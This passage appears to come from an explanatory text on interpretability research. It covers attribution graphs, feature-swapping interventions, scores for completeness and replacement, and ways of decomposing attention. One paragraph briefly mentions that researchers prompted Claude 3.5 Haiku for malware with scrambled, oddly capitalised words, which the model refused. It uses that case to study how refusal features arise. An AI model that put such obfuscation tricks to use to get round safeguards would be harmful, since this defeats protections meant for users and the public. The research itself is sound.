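A prompt that requires two facts is a better test of whether a graph can recover intermediate steps. The Kobe Bryant experiment found features for his team, his state and capitals, but could not show which of them led to which. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used circuit tracing on a simpler two-fact prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, answered "Austin" with 98% probability.

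The graph contains two routes to the answer, Austin. In one, the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas. In the other, it uses a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, with some help from features for the word "state". Features for "capital" activate features that make the model say the name of a capital. Together, the Texas features and the say-a-capital features make "Austin" a more likely output, both directly and by activating features for saying "Austin". The shortcut is an edge from the Dallas features straight to the features for saying "Austin".

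Each feature in the Texas supernode represents something connected with Texas but more specific than the state itself. Lindsey and colleagues grouped these features because their connection to Texas is what matters on this prompt. They chose the labels and groups before running any interventions, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the say-a-capital features. The model then named other state capitals, with Albany and Sacramento at about a third each. Suppressing the say-a-capital features made it continue with words that were not capitals. So the model can lose the information about which state the prompt concerns and still output a capital, as one would expect if the two paths are separate.

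The strongest evidence comes from replacing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a group of California features in the corresponding place. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, set the Texas features to minus twice their normal strength and switched on the California features. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with places taken from four other prompts, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

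| Features that replace Texas | Strength | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Swapping features is a much stricter test than suppressing them, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin" but few would make it say "Victoria". The swaps also show that the later part of the circuit is general, since it finds the capital of whichever place the researchers insert. However, places outside the United States had to be inserted at four times the strength, which may mean their features fit this circuit less naturally.

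The answer changed even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the shortcut was not strong enough to preserve the original answer. But the interventions set features well above their normal strength and pushed the Texas features below zero. They show that the Texas step can determine the answer, not how much of the original 98% came from that step and how much from the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues present this example as one of their successes, and their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

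### The same steps in another model

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on it. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, and used it to look for the Texas step in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. As in Haiku, they found Texas features on the Dallas prompt and California features on the Oakland prompt.

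To swap the states, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10 in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to about 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. The effect was weaker than in Haiku despite a stronger intervention, but Gemma was also much less certain of the right answer before the intervention. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that Gemma's graph also has shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. The combination of a two-step route and a shortcut therefore occurs in more than one company's model and with more than one transcoder.

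A single example might not be typical. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested Gemma on 100 such prompts, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. They had the language model GPT-5 mini describe the features in each pruned graph and sort them into supernodes. It produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the others, GPT-5 mini missed the relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features.

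GPT-5 mini also received the prompt and the model's most likely answers, so it could have guessed that there should be a Texas group and assembled one from loosely related features. Steering checks this. Switching the groups off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their strength raised it, even on prompts that Gemma had answered wrongly. This is good evidence that the intermediate step is common on prompts of this type, though it doesn't show that models use such steps for harder questions.

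### Tools and uses since 2025

The library from Hanna and colleagues works with open models of up to 14 billion parameters, and its documentation uses the Jordan prompt as the example. A user loads a model and its transcoders, calculates a graph, prunes it, and can then steer features to test the graph. By default, the graph traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* lets users do the same on a website without programming. By the time of the joint review, users had made more than 7,000 graphs there.

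Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, a CLT with 5 million features would take over 3,800 hours. Many open graphs therefore use per-layer transcoders, which are easier to train but give longer paths. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library that aims to make CLTs practical at larger scale. *ADAG* traces a similar capitals task through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without transcoders.

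Hanna and colleagues also traced the Jordan prompt in Spanish, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which Gemma normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph contained separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish text. When they set the Spanish features to minus twice their normal value, the model continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". Jordan never played for Boston, but the continuation is still about basketball, so the model appears to represent the sport and the language at least partly separately.

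Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied CLTs to GPT-2 and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, while others promoted them regardless of the input. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use here. These partial rules differ from the mechanism earlier researchers had described. According to the joint review, the narrow features probably result from training transcoders to keep few features active.

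Other researchers have adapted the graphs to new kinds of model and output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to models that process images as well as text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each step of a model's written reasoning to check that step. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examines why a reasoning model wrote "Wait" after it had reached an answer to a maths problem. The features that contributed most were ones that promote words for backtracking.

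Reading the graphs is still slow, since labelling and grouping the features of a single graph can take a researcher one or two hours. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce this work by grouping features according to how they respond to related prompts. The method of Patel and colleagues costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, its groups scored at least as well as the human ones on automated tests of interpretability. But it uses only descriptions of the features and ignores their positions, layers and the edges between them, and on arithmetic prompts its labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure. Hanna and colleagues also point out that nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs of many prompts into one account of how a model does a task, a problem that faster labelling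 would not solve.

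## How much of the computation does the graph capture?

The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, but some of them come from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Two graphs of the Jordan prompt could both account for the full logit of "basketball", but one with 60% of its influence coming from error nodes would explain much less than one with 5%.

### Two scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. Both use the same unsigned shares as the influence calculation for the four-node Jordan graph.

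*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or words rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the answer more. The replacement score applies to whole paths instead of single nodes, and is the fraction of the influence on the answer that starts at the words of the prompt and reaches the logit entirely through features.

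Suppose a graph has a single feature, F. The logit gets 0.8 of its input from F and 0.2 from an error node. F gets 0.7 of its input from the words and 0.3 from another error node. The only path from the words to the logit goes through F, so

replacement = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The errors account for the remaining 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. For completeness, the logit has a weight of 1 and F has a weight of 0.8, its influence on the logit. Words and error nodes receive no input, so they don't enter the average:

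completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.36 / 1.8 ≈ 0.76.

Completeness gives partial credit for a node that is mostly explained, while replacement falls with each step in a path. If each node in a graph got 80% of its input from words and features, completeness would be 0.8 regardless of path length. Replacement would be 0.64 if all paths had two steps and 0.41 if they had four.

Neither score tests sufficiency, so a replacement score of 0.56 does not mean that the features alone would produce 56% of the logit, or any particular probability. The scores ignore signs, so if one error node adds 3 points and another subtracts 3, they count as 6 points of unexplained input even though they cancel out.

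### Scores in practice

Running the replacement model without its error corrections comes closer to a real sufficiency test, because nothing then makes up for what the features miss. With the largest CLT, which has 10 million features, it agreed with the 18-layer model on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues avoided trivially easy tokens by including only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The original model answered the Jordan prompt correctly with 65% confidence, which is within the tested range, but an average doesn't show whether the uncorrected replacement model would also answer "basketball".

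The same CLT reproduced the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas experiment, had 30 million features. Its error was higher, at 21.7%, even though it used an average of 235 active features per token, compared with 88 for the smaller model's CLT.

The blog post *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* gives scores for a sports prompt about Michael Jordan in Gemma-2-2B. These scores appear below with an example from Ameisen and colleagues, in which the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone".

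| Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Telephone", cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| "Telephone", per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Michael Jordan, all features in the pruned graph | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Michael Jordan, only features in named groups | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The two "telephone" graphs have nearly the same completeness, but per-layer transcoders do much worse on replacement. This is expected because their paths are longer, and each extra step can add error. In the Jordan graph, about 31% of the influence on the answer starts outside the features and words that the graph shows. That share rises to just over half when a researcher keeps only the features that belong to a named group.

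Improving the transcoders in one respect doesn't always improve the scores. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. The gap between the two sets of probabilities fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. They also added a direct linear connection to each transcoder. This reduced the reconstruction error without raising the replacement score, perhaps because the connection carried errors forward from earlier layers.

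### When errors hide the mechanism

An average score can hide a gap at the step that matters. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled words with erratic capital letters to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal at the start of the model's reply, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated them. They had trained the CLT mostly on ordinary text, so it had little chance of learning features for words like these.

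Hanna and colleagues give the same warning about graphs in open models. An error node still has a layer and a position. If a large share of the input to the basketball features came from an error node at "Jordan" in layer 5, a researcher would know where to look for the missing information, but not whether it was about the athlete, his sport or something he has in common with other celebrities.

This problem is probably smaller for Michael Jordan than for an obscure athlete, since transcoders are most likely to lack features for rare concepts. A good score on the Jordan prompt therefore wouldn't show that the method can explain factual recall in general.

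### From the full graph to the diagram

Pruning makes a graph readable but leaves out more of the computation. To score a pruned graph, researchers treat the removed nodes as errors. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues do this by adding each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position.

The four-node Jordan graph had no errors, so it scored 1 on both completeness and replacement. The default pruning rule removes its "sport" feature, which supplied a quarter of the basketball feature's input and a quarter of the logit's direct input. This lowers completeness to 0.75. Replacement falls to 0.625 because only the influence that starts at the Jordan feature still counts.

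For the acronym prompt from the previous section, Ameisen and colleagues report how completeness changes with the amount of pruning:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 leaves much less to read but lowers completeness by 0.17. Pruning it further, to 27 nodes, lowers completeness by another 0.12. Researchers can also shrink the graph by training the transcoder to use fewer features. Lindsey and colleagues found that combining the two methods works best. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as one wants to keep, then pruning the rest.

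The simplified diagrams that most people see are smaller still, and Ameisen and colleagues did not measure their sufficiency.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports scores for a public graph of the Dallas prompt in Gemma, in which a person had sorted 21 features into five groups. Its completeness score was 0.70 and its replacement score was 0.30. The paper's automatic method sorted 458 features into eight groups and raised completeness to 0.83 and replacement to 0.53. A diagram built from 458 features is much harder to check by hand, and nearly half of the influence still comes from outside it.

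The simplified Jordan diagram can therefore support the claim that information about the name and the word "sport" contributes to "basketball" by the routes shown, but not that those groups are enough to produce the answer, let alone with a probability of 65%. To test that, researchers would have to keep only the features in the diagram, choose a replacement for everything else, run the model, and report the resulting probability.

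### Does the original model behave as the graph predicts?

As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the prompt researchers built it for. If someone suppresses the Jordan feature, the true reconstruction error changes, but the constant that corrects for it stays the same.

Ameisen and colleagues first tested whether a feature's influence predicts how much it matters. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in turn and measured the change in the original model's output probabilities. A feature's influence through all paths predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This is a good reason to rank features by influence, especially since activation had already proved a poor guide to which features matter in the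 Kobe Bryant experiment.

They then tested pairs of features, again on 20 prompts. They ablated the earlier feature in each pair and measured how much the later one changed, relative to its original activation. The graph's influence scores and the measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had a high influence score but no measured effect, or the reverse.

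This suggests that most of the strong connections in these graphs exist in the original model. But the test ignored signs, so it would count a connection as confirmed even if the feature raised a target that the graph predicted it would lower. The test also held attention fixed, and some of the agreement comes from direct edges, which are very hard to refute.

#### Why direct edges nearly always pass

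In the four-node graph, the Jordan feature has an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 1.5 to the basketball feature. If a researcher sets the activation to −2, the basketball feature's input should fall by 4 × 1.5 = 6, from 4 to −2. The intervention subtracts the Jordan feature's output direction, and the frozen attention heads carry the change to the final "of". These are the same multiplications that gave the edge its value. If the intervention covers every layer up to the one where the basketball feature reads, no MLP layer in between can respond to the change, so the result is guaranteed.

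The graph also predicts that the basketball feature will switch off, lowering the logit for "basketball" further. This second effect is not guaranteed, because the original model's MLP layers have to produce it.

#### Errors grow with distance

Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test, making the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and comparing the effects layer by layer. They changed earlier features, added the directions that features read, and added random directions. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, the value for two vectors of equal length at that angle.

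The differences grew much larger over later layers. The direction of the effect became gradually less accurate, and its size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size goes wrong because the local replacement model freezes the factors that rescale the residual stream, while the original model recalculates them. Larger CLTs were slightly worse on direction and had bigger errors in size, even though they reconstruct activations better and have higher coverage scores. A graph can therefore cover more of the computation without better predicting the effects of interventions.

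This matters for the Jordan prompt because the path from the name to the answer crosses most of the model. One of the features at "Jordan" is in layer 1, and the answer comes after layer 18. The graph is most reliable for a short stretch of this path and least reliable for the effect of an early change on the final probability.

The successful experiments on whole groups of features are compatible with these results because they are a much weaker test. Researchers usually check whether suppressing one group lowers another group's activity and changes the answer, not how much each feature changes. Ameisen and colleagues say that a fully accurate graph would predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

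#### Why steering needs exaggerated strengths

Ameisen and colleagues believe that they need negative or unusually high activations because their interventions capture each mechanism only in part.

Suppose information about Jordan adds 5 points to the logit for "basketball", 3 from features in the Jordan group and 2 from error nodes. Setting the features to zero leaves 2 points, which may be enough to keep the answer. Setting them to minus their normal value gives −3 + 2 = −1, so the information now lowers the logit by 1 point. Setting the group to zero also leaves part of the contribution in place when the group is missing some of the relevant features. The interventions are also less effective because the researchers change a CLT feature's output in only some of the layers it writes to.

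Strong steering can therefore compensate for an incomplete group of features, but it exaggerates what the group contributed. In this example, setting the features to minus their normal value removes 6 points, although they contributed only 3.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

A graph could score 1 on both coverage measures and still leave out something decisive, because by default it excludes inactive features, whose outgoing edges are zero.

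But a model's answer can depend on a feature staying off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people and things suppress them. Suppose a question about an athlete adds 3 points to a "can't answer" feature and a famous name subtracts 5. For Michael Jordan the total is −2, so the feature is off and the model can name a sport. For an unknown name such as "Michael Batkin" the total stays at 3, and the feature pushes the model to decline. The suppression is part of why the model answers the question about Jordan, but the graph for that question would show neither the feature nor the −5.

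Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts about known names with prompts about unknown ones, including this pair, and looking for those active on at least one prompt of each pair. Researchers can then add the inactive features to the graph by hand. They need the same information to explain an invented answer, because they have to know what switched the "can't answer" features off.

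This only works if researchers know which comparison to make. On any prompt, a large CLT has millions of inactive features, nearly all of them irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for those that are "one ablation away" from being active, which would switch on if a researcher removed a single active feature. In the example, removing the famous-name feature would switch on "can't answer". This search would miss a feature that either of two others can suppress alone, much as ablating one path at a time misses a backup.

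In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues still list this as an open question. They observe that graphs explain why a model behaved one way, but not why it didn't behave another way.

It is unclear how far the Batkin result applies to the 18-layer model in the original Jordan experiment. Anthropic trained that model only to predict text, without the further training that makes Haiku an assistant, so it may have no comparable features for declining to answer. Its graph could still omit other suppressed features. For example, if the word "sport" would normally activate a football feature and Jordan's name suppressed it, the graph would show the negative edges from the basketball features to the "football" logit but not the football feature.

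### Do the groups match their labels?

The coverage scores depend on which features a diagram includes, and hardly at all on how a researcher groups them. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* grouped the same 172 features of the Jordan graph in three ways and found the scores almost unchanged, so a diagram with meaningless groups could score as well as one with sensible groups.

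In the latest version of the probe-prompting study, Birardi and Paulo test the groups by swapping them. Their method checks each feature in a graph on four or five related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and records where the feature is most active. It then applies fixed rules to give the feature a role and a name. One feature looked like a detector for the word "is" on the original prompt. On the other prompts it was most active on various small words just before "capital", so the method labelled it as making the model say "capital".

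They ran 44,596 interventions in Gemma-2-2B on two-step questions. The questions asked for the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book in which a character appears, the founder of the company that makes a product, or the first name of a painting's artist. To change the answer from Indiana's capital to Minnesota's, for example, they suppressed the groups from the Indiana graph and amplified the matching groups from the Minnesota graph. A swap counted as a success if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation. They let attention change freely, so this test was harder than the ones with frozen attention.

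| Domain | Pairs | All groups, fixed strength | Best setting for each pair | Random features, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The best-setting results measure what the groups can do after a search. For every pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and, where these failed, other strengths, then counted the best result. They tried only three sets of random features per pair, so the random features had fewer chances to succeed. The figures for state capitals also seem to contain a mistake. Random features succeeded 4.6% of the time at the fixed strength but less often at the best setting, which is impossible if the best setting counts the best of several attempts. Even so, the labelled groups did much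 better than random ones at the fixed strength, except for books and paintings, where the difference was only a few percentage points.

Choosing features by influence didn't work nearly as well. Birardi and Paulo took the most influential features in each graph until their combined influence matched that of the labelled groups. Swapping these changed the capital to the intended one in only 4.2% of cases. A feature can strongly influence "Austin" because it helps with any question about a capital, and amplifying such a feature doesn't favour one state over another.

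Some of the successful swaps are unsurprising because the groups include features that promote the answer itself. Amplifying a feature that makes the model output "Austin" reveals little about how the model normally reaches that answer. Swapping only the state features gives better evidence for an intermediate step, and this succeeded 24.1% of the time at the fixed strength. Swapping only the city features succeeded 8.3% of the time, and adding them to the other two groups made the results worse.

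The random swaps made the original answer disappear in 74% to 88% of cases, and in three of the four domains they did so more often than swaps of the labelled groups. So even if "basketball" disappears when a researcher strongly disturbs a group labelled "Michael Jordan", the label may still be wrong, since disturbing unrelated features might have had the same effect. The random swaps included strong amplification, so suppression alone would probably be less disruptive. The Jordan experiment by Ameisen and colleagues also had another check, because the "sport" features stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the name.

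For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic groups with human-made ones by trying to change the model's answer from the capital of each of the 49 other states to Austin. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human-made ones for 38, but the human-made groups needed only about four amplified features per attempt, compared with 97. The human-made diagram, with a replacement score of 0.30, could therefore control the answer almost as well as a much more complete one. Control over the answer doesn't show that a diagram covers most of the computation, and an end-to-end explanation needs both.

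### How often do the graphs help?

Anthropic estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The people who developed the method made this judgement without a fixed threshold for "satisfying", and the estimate depends on which prompts they chose.

Newer figures are higher but come from a much narrower range of prompts. Patel and colleagues found the expected intermediate group for nearly all of their questions about capitals, and Birardi and Paulo report average scores of 0.89 for completeness and 0.69 for replacement across 82 graphs. All of these graphs concern short factual prompts with a known intermediate step, so researchers knew what to look for, which was not true of every prompt behind Anthropic's estimate. Success varied even among these prompts, with weak results for paintings. Birardi and Paulo attribute those results partly to errors,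 which made up 17% of the nodes in the painting graphs, the highest rate of the four domains.

Even a graph without error nodes would leave the attention weights unexplained, and neither score measures this gap. When a head carries information from "Jordan" to the final "of", both scores count the edge as fully explained.

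## Why did the model attend to the words it did?

Circuit tracing freezes the attention weights, so a graph of the Jordan prompt doesn't explain why the heads at "of" attended to "Jordan" and not to "plays". It also doesn't show which heads carried the information, because each edge combines all the routes between two features.

On some prompts, the original graph leaves out the main thing we want to explain. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and gave it three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". The original graph had a direct edge to this output from features for the letter B at the place where it appears in the prompt. The graph therefore traced the answer to the B in the prompt, but it couldn't explain why the model copied that letter and not the A or the C.

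### Splitting an attention score into features

A head's attention weights come from scores, one for each pair of positions. If x(q) is the vector at the position that attends (the query side) and x(k) is the vector at the position it might attend to (the key side), then

score = x(q) · W · x(k),

where the matrix W combines the head's query and key weights. Kamath and colleagues train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which lets them write each vector as a sum of feature directions, a constant bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

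score = Σ a(i) × a(j) × S(i, j) + terms that involve a bias or an error.

Here a(i) is the activation of a query-side feature, a(j) is the activation of a key-side feature, and S(i, j) is the strength of their interaction in this head. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same sum and distinguishes S(i, j), which depends only on the model's weights, from the activations, which change with the prompt. Kamath and colleagues call the terms of this sum QK attributions.

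Suppose two features are active at "of" and two at "Jordan", with these invented values:

| | "Athlete" at "Jordan", activation 3 | "Surname" at "Jordan", activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sport" at "of", activation 2 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "Preposition" at "of", activation 1 | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4 |

The four terms add up to 3. If the bias terms add 0.6 and the error terms add 0.4, the score is 4. One pair contributes three quarters of that, so the score is high mainly because the prompt asks for a sport and Jordan is an athlete. The 0.4 from the error terms remains unexplained.

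Real scores have far more terms. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that attention can depend on the balance between many positive and negative pairs, which is hard to express as a readable rule. A head may also copy different features from the ones that attract its attention. For example, an "athlete" feature could draw a head to "Jordan", where the head then copies a basketball feature.

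### Which heads carried the information?

QK attributions explain one head at a time, so researchers first need to know which heads matter for an edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because two features can be many layers apart. At each layer in between, the information can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads. With 12 heads per layer, ten layers allow 13^10 routes, or about 138 billion, even without counting the positions at which they could stop.

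Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using the features of their residual-stream autoencoders as the nodes of the graph and connecting only features in adjacent layers. A route between two nodes can then pass through at most one head. The part of an edge that attention carries is a sum with one term per head, called the head loading:

loading(h) = a(s) × a(t) × (v(t) · OV(h) · v(s)) × A(h).

The source feature s and target feature t have activations a(s) and a(t) and directions v(s) and v(t). OV(h) is the matrix that determines what head h copies, and A(h) is the head's attention weight between the two features' positions. If one head contributes 2.4 to an edge and another contributes 0.6, a researcher would start with the first head's QK attributions.

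Residual-stream autoencoders give a worse account of the MLP layers than transcoders do. Transcoders made the effect of one feature on another linear, but the autoencoders leave the original MLP layers in place. An edge through such a layer is based on a gradient, like the attributions in the Kobe Bryant experiment, and can be a very poor estimate of the effect of switching a feature off. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that these edges may be impossible to interpret or may apply only to that one prompt. They also tried training features on the outputs of the attention layers, and training a substitute for those layers, but errors built up across layers and dominated the graphs. For the Jordan prompt, using residual-stream autoencoders probably improves the explanation of the later layers, where attention heads collect the sport, but worsens that of the early layers, where MLPs look it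 up.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) also trains a substitute for attention layers. Combining this substitute with transcoders in a two-layer model gave a clear graph of induction, but the model was too limited to show much else.

Head loadings can reveal a mechanism that the features alone don't show. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the decisive features received strong input from fairly similar features at "banana", but different heads carried that input, which explained the different answers. Together, the features for "banana" and "yellow" raised the attention scores of heads that signal that a statement is plausible and lowered those of heads that signal that something is wrong. With "red", the effects were reversed. When Kamath and colleagues weakened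 a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer to the yellow question changed to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls a banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question.

### How the model found the right option

In the World War II question, a fairly small group of heads carried the information about B. On the key side, their attention depended on "correct answer" features at the tokens of option B. These features interacted with the heads' query-side bias, which makes the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. They also interacted with features for having to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthen this tendency.

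To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features at option B on the key side, in some tests also adding the same features at option A or C. The model's answer shifted with the features, as the mechanism predicts. The tests are well designed because they change where the heads attend without directly changing what the heads copy.

In the graph, the "correct answer" features appear to combine information about 1945 with the question's information about the end of the war. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace this further because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions. They explained how the model found the letter of the option it had marked as correct, but not how it retrieved the fact that the war ended in 1945.

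A later study by the same group, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), shows that one of these heads has a broader role than this prompt suggests. In ordinary text, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped with classifying sentiment and with dialogues between two speakers. In each case, it seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy something stored there. Luger and colleagues suspect that this is one general behaviour, but they don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

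They also found that QK attributions from single examples can suggest a rule that is too broad. One head connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its attributions suggested it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Guessing a head's purpose from the words it attends to is even riskier. Another head attends from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid. It turned out to attend to items that don't belong with the others. In 185 sentences that each listed four cities from one country and one foreign city, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. Likewise, a head that attends from "sport" to an athlete's name may not be looking up the athlete's sport.

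### When other heads step in

Kamath and colleagues also studied an induction prompt, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that copied the name responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of these heads' attention scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

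They had to steer roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts attending to it and compensates. In support of this, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of all the others.

The same could happen on the Jordan prompt. Freezing attention prevents this kind of self-repair, so experiments with frozen attention can make a head look more necessary than it is when the model runs normally.

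### Competition between positions

A high score doesn't guarantee a high attention weight. Softmax computes the weights by applying an exponential to every score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose "Jordan" has a score of 4, "sport" has a score of 3 and the other positions have scores too low to matter. "Jordan" then gets 73% of the attention. If the score of "sport" rises to 5, the share of "Jordan" falls to 27%, although no term in its own score has changed.

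A large term can also be irrelevant. If a feature at "of" adds 10 points to the score of every position, it comes first in each list of QK attributions but has no effect on the attention weights.

Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but must look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend somewhere else. Luger and colleagues note that a head could follow a priority rule, such as attending to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise. They have studied only one pair of positions at a time, which would not reveal such a rule.

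### Looking for a chosen property

Other methods explain attention without training any features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that a researcher thinks a head uses. They collect many pairs of query vectors q and key vectors k, some in which the property matches and some in which it doesn't, and calculate

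ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match].

Each average is a matrix that records which directions in the queries and keys tend to occur together. If the two groups differ only in the chosen property, everything else cancels out. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, then gives the directions that encode the property and shows how many there are.

In small trained heads with known properties, this method recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had room for all of them. When the head had too little room, it used superposition and the method failed to separate the properties.

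Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, needed only one direction. Swapping the coordinates along these five directions between a fruit and an animal moved much of the attention from one to the other, far more than swapping along five random directions did. Some of the attention didn't move, so the heads must also use something else.

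In a second task, the model had to keep track of which of nine objects was in which box. Some heads used both the object's identity, which took nine or ten directions, and its place in the order, which took two or three. Changing both moved most of the attention to another box. The method also shows how much of each score these directions leave unexplained. Its main weakness is that researchers must already know which property to look for. They could test whether a head attends to "Jordan" because he is an athlete, but only if they had already thought of that explanation.

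### Tracing attention decisions

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, let the head's own weights supply the candidates. Their method, ACC++, applies singular value decomposition to the matrix W, which gives pairs of directions u(n) and v(n) with strengths σ(n). The score becomes

score = Σ σ(n) × (x(q) · u(n)) × (v(n) · x(k)).

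Each pair is a channel through which earlier parts of the model can influence the head. ACC++ splits the residual stream into the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers, and considers what each component wrote along each direction. It ranks these candidate signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, so the ranking also reflects their effect on competing positions. It then removes the top-ranked signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are its explanation of why the head attended there.

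The method begins with the parts that directly affect the answer's logit and repeats this search for every head it finds. It needs one run of the model, with no transcoders and no comparison prompts. Franco and colleagues tested it on indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John. The circuits were much smaller than those from the earlier version of the method, ACC:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
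|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
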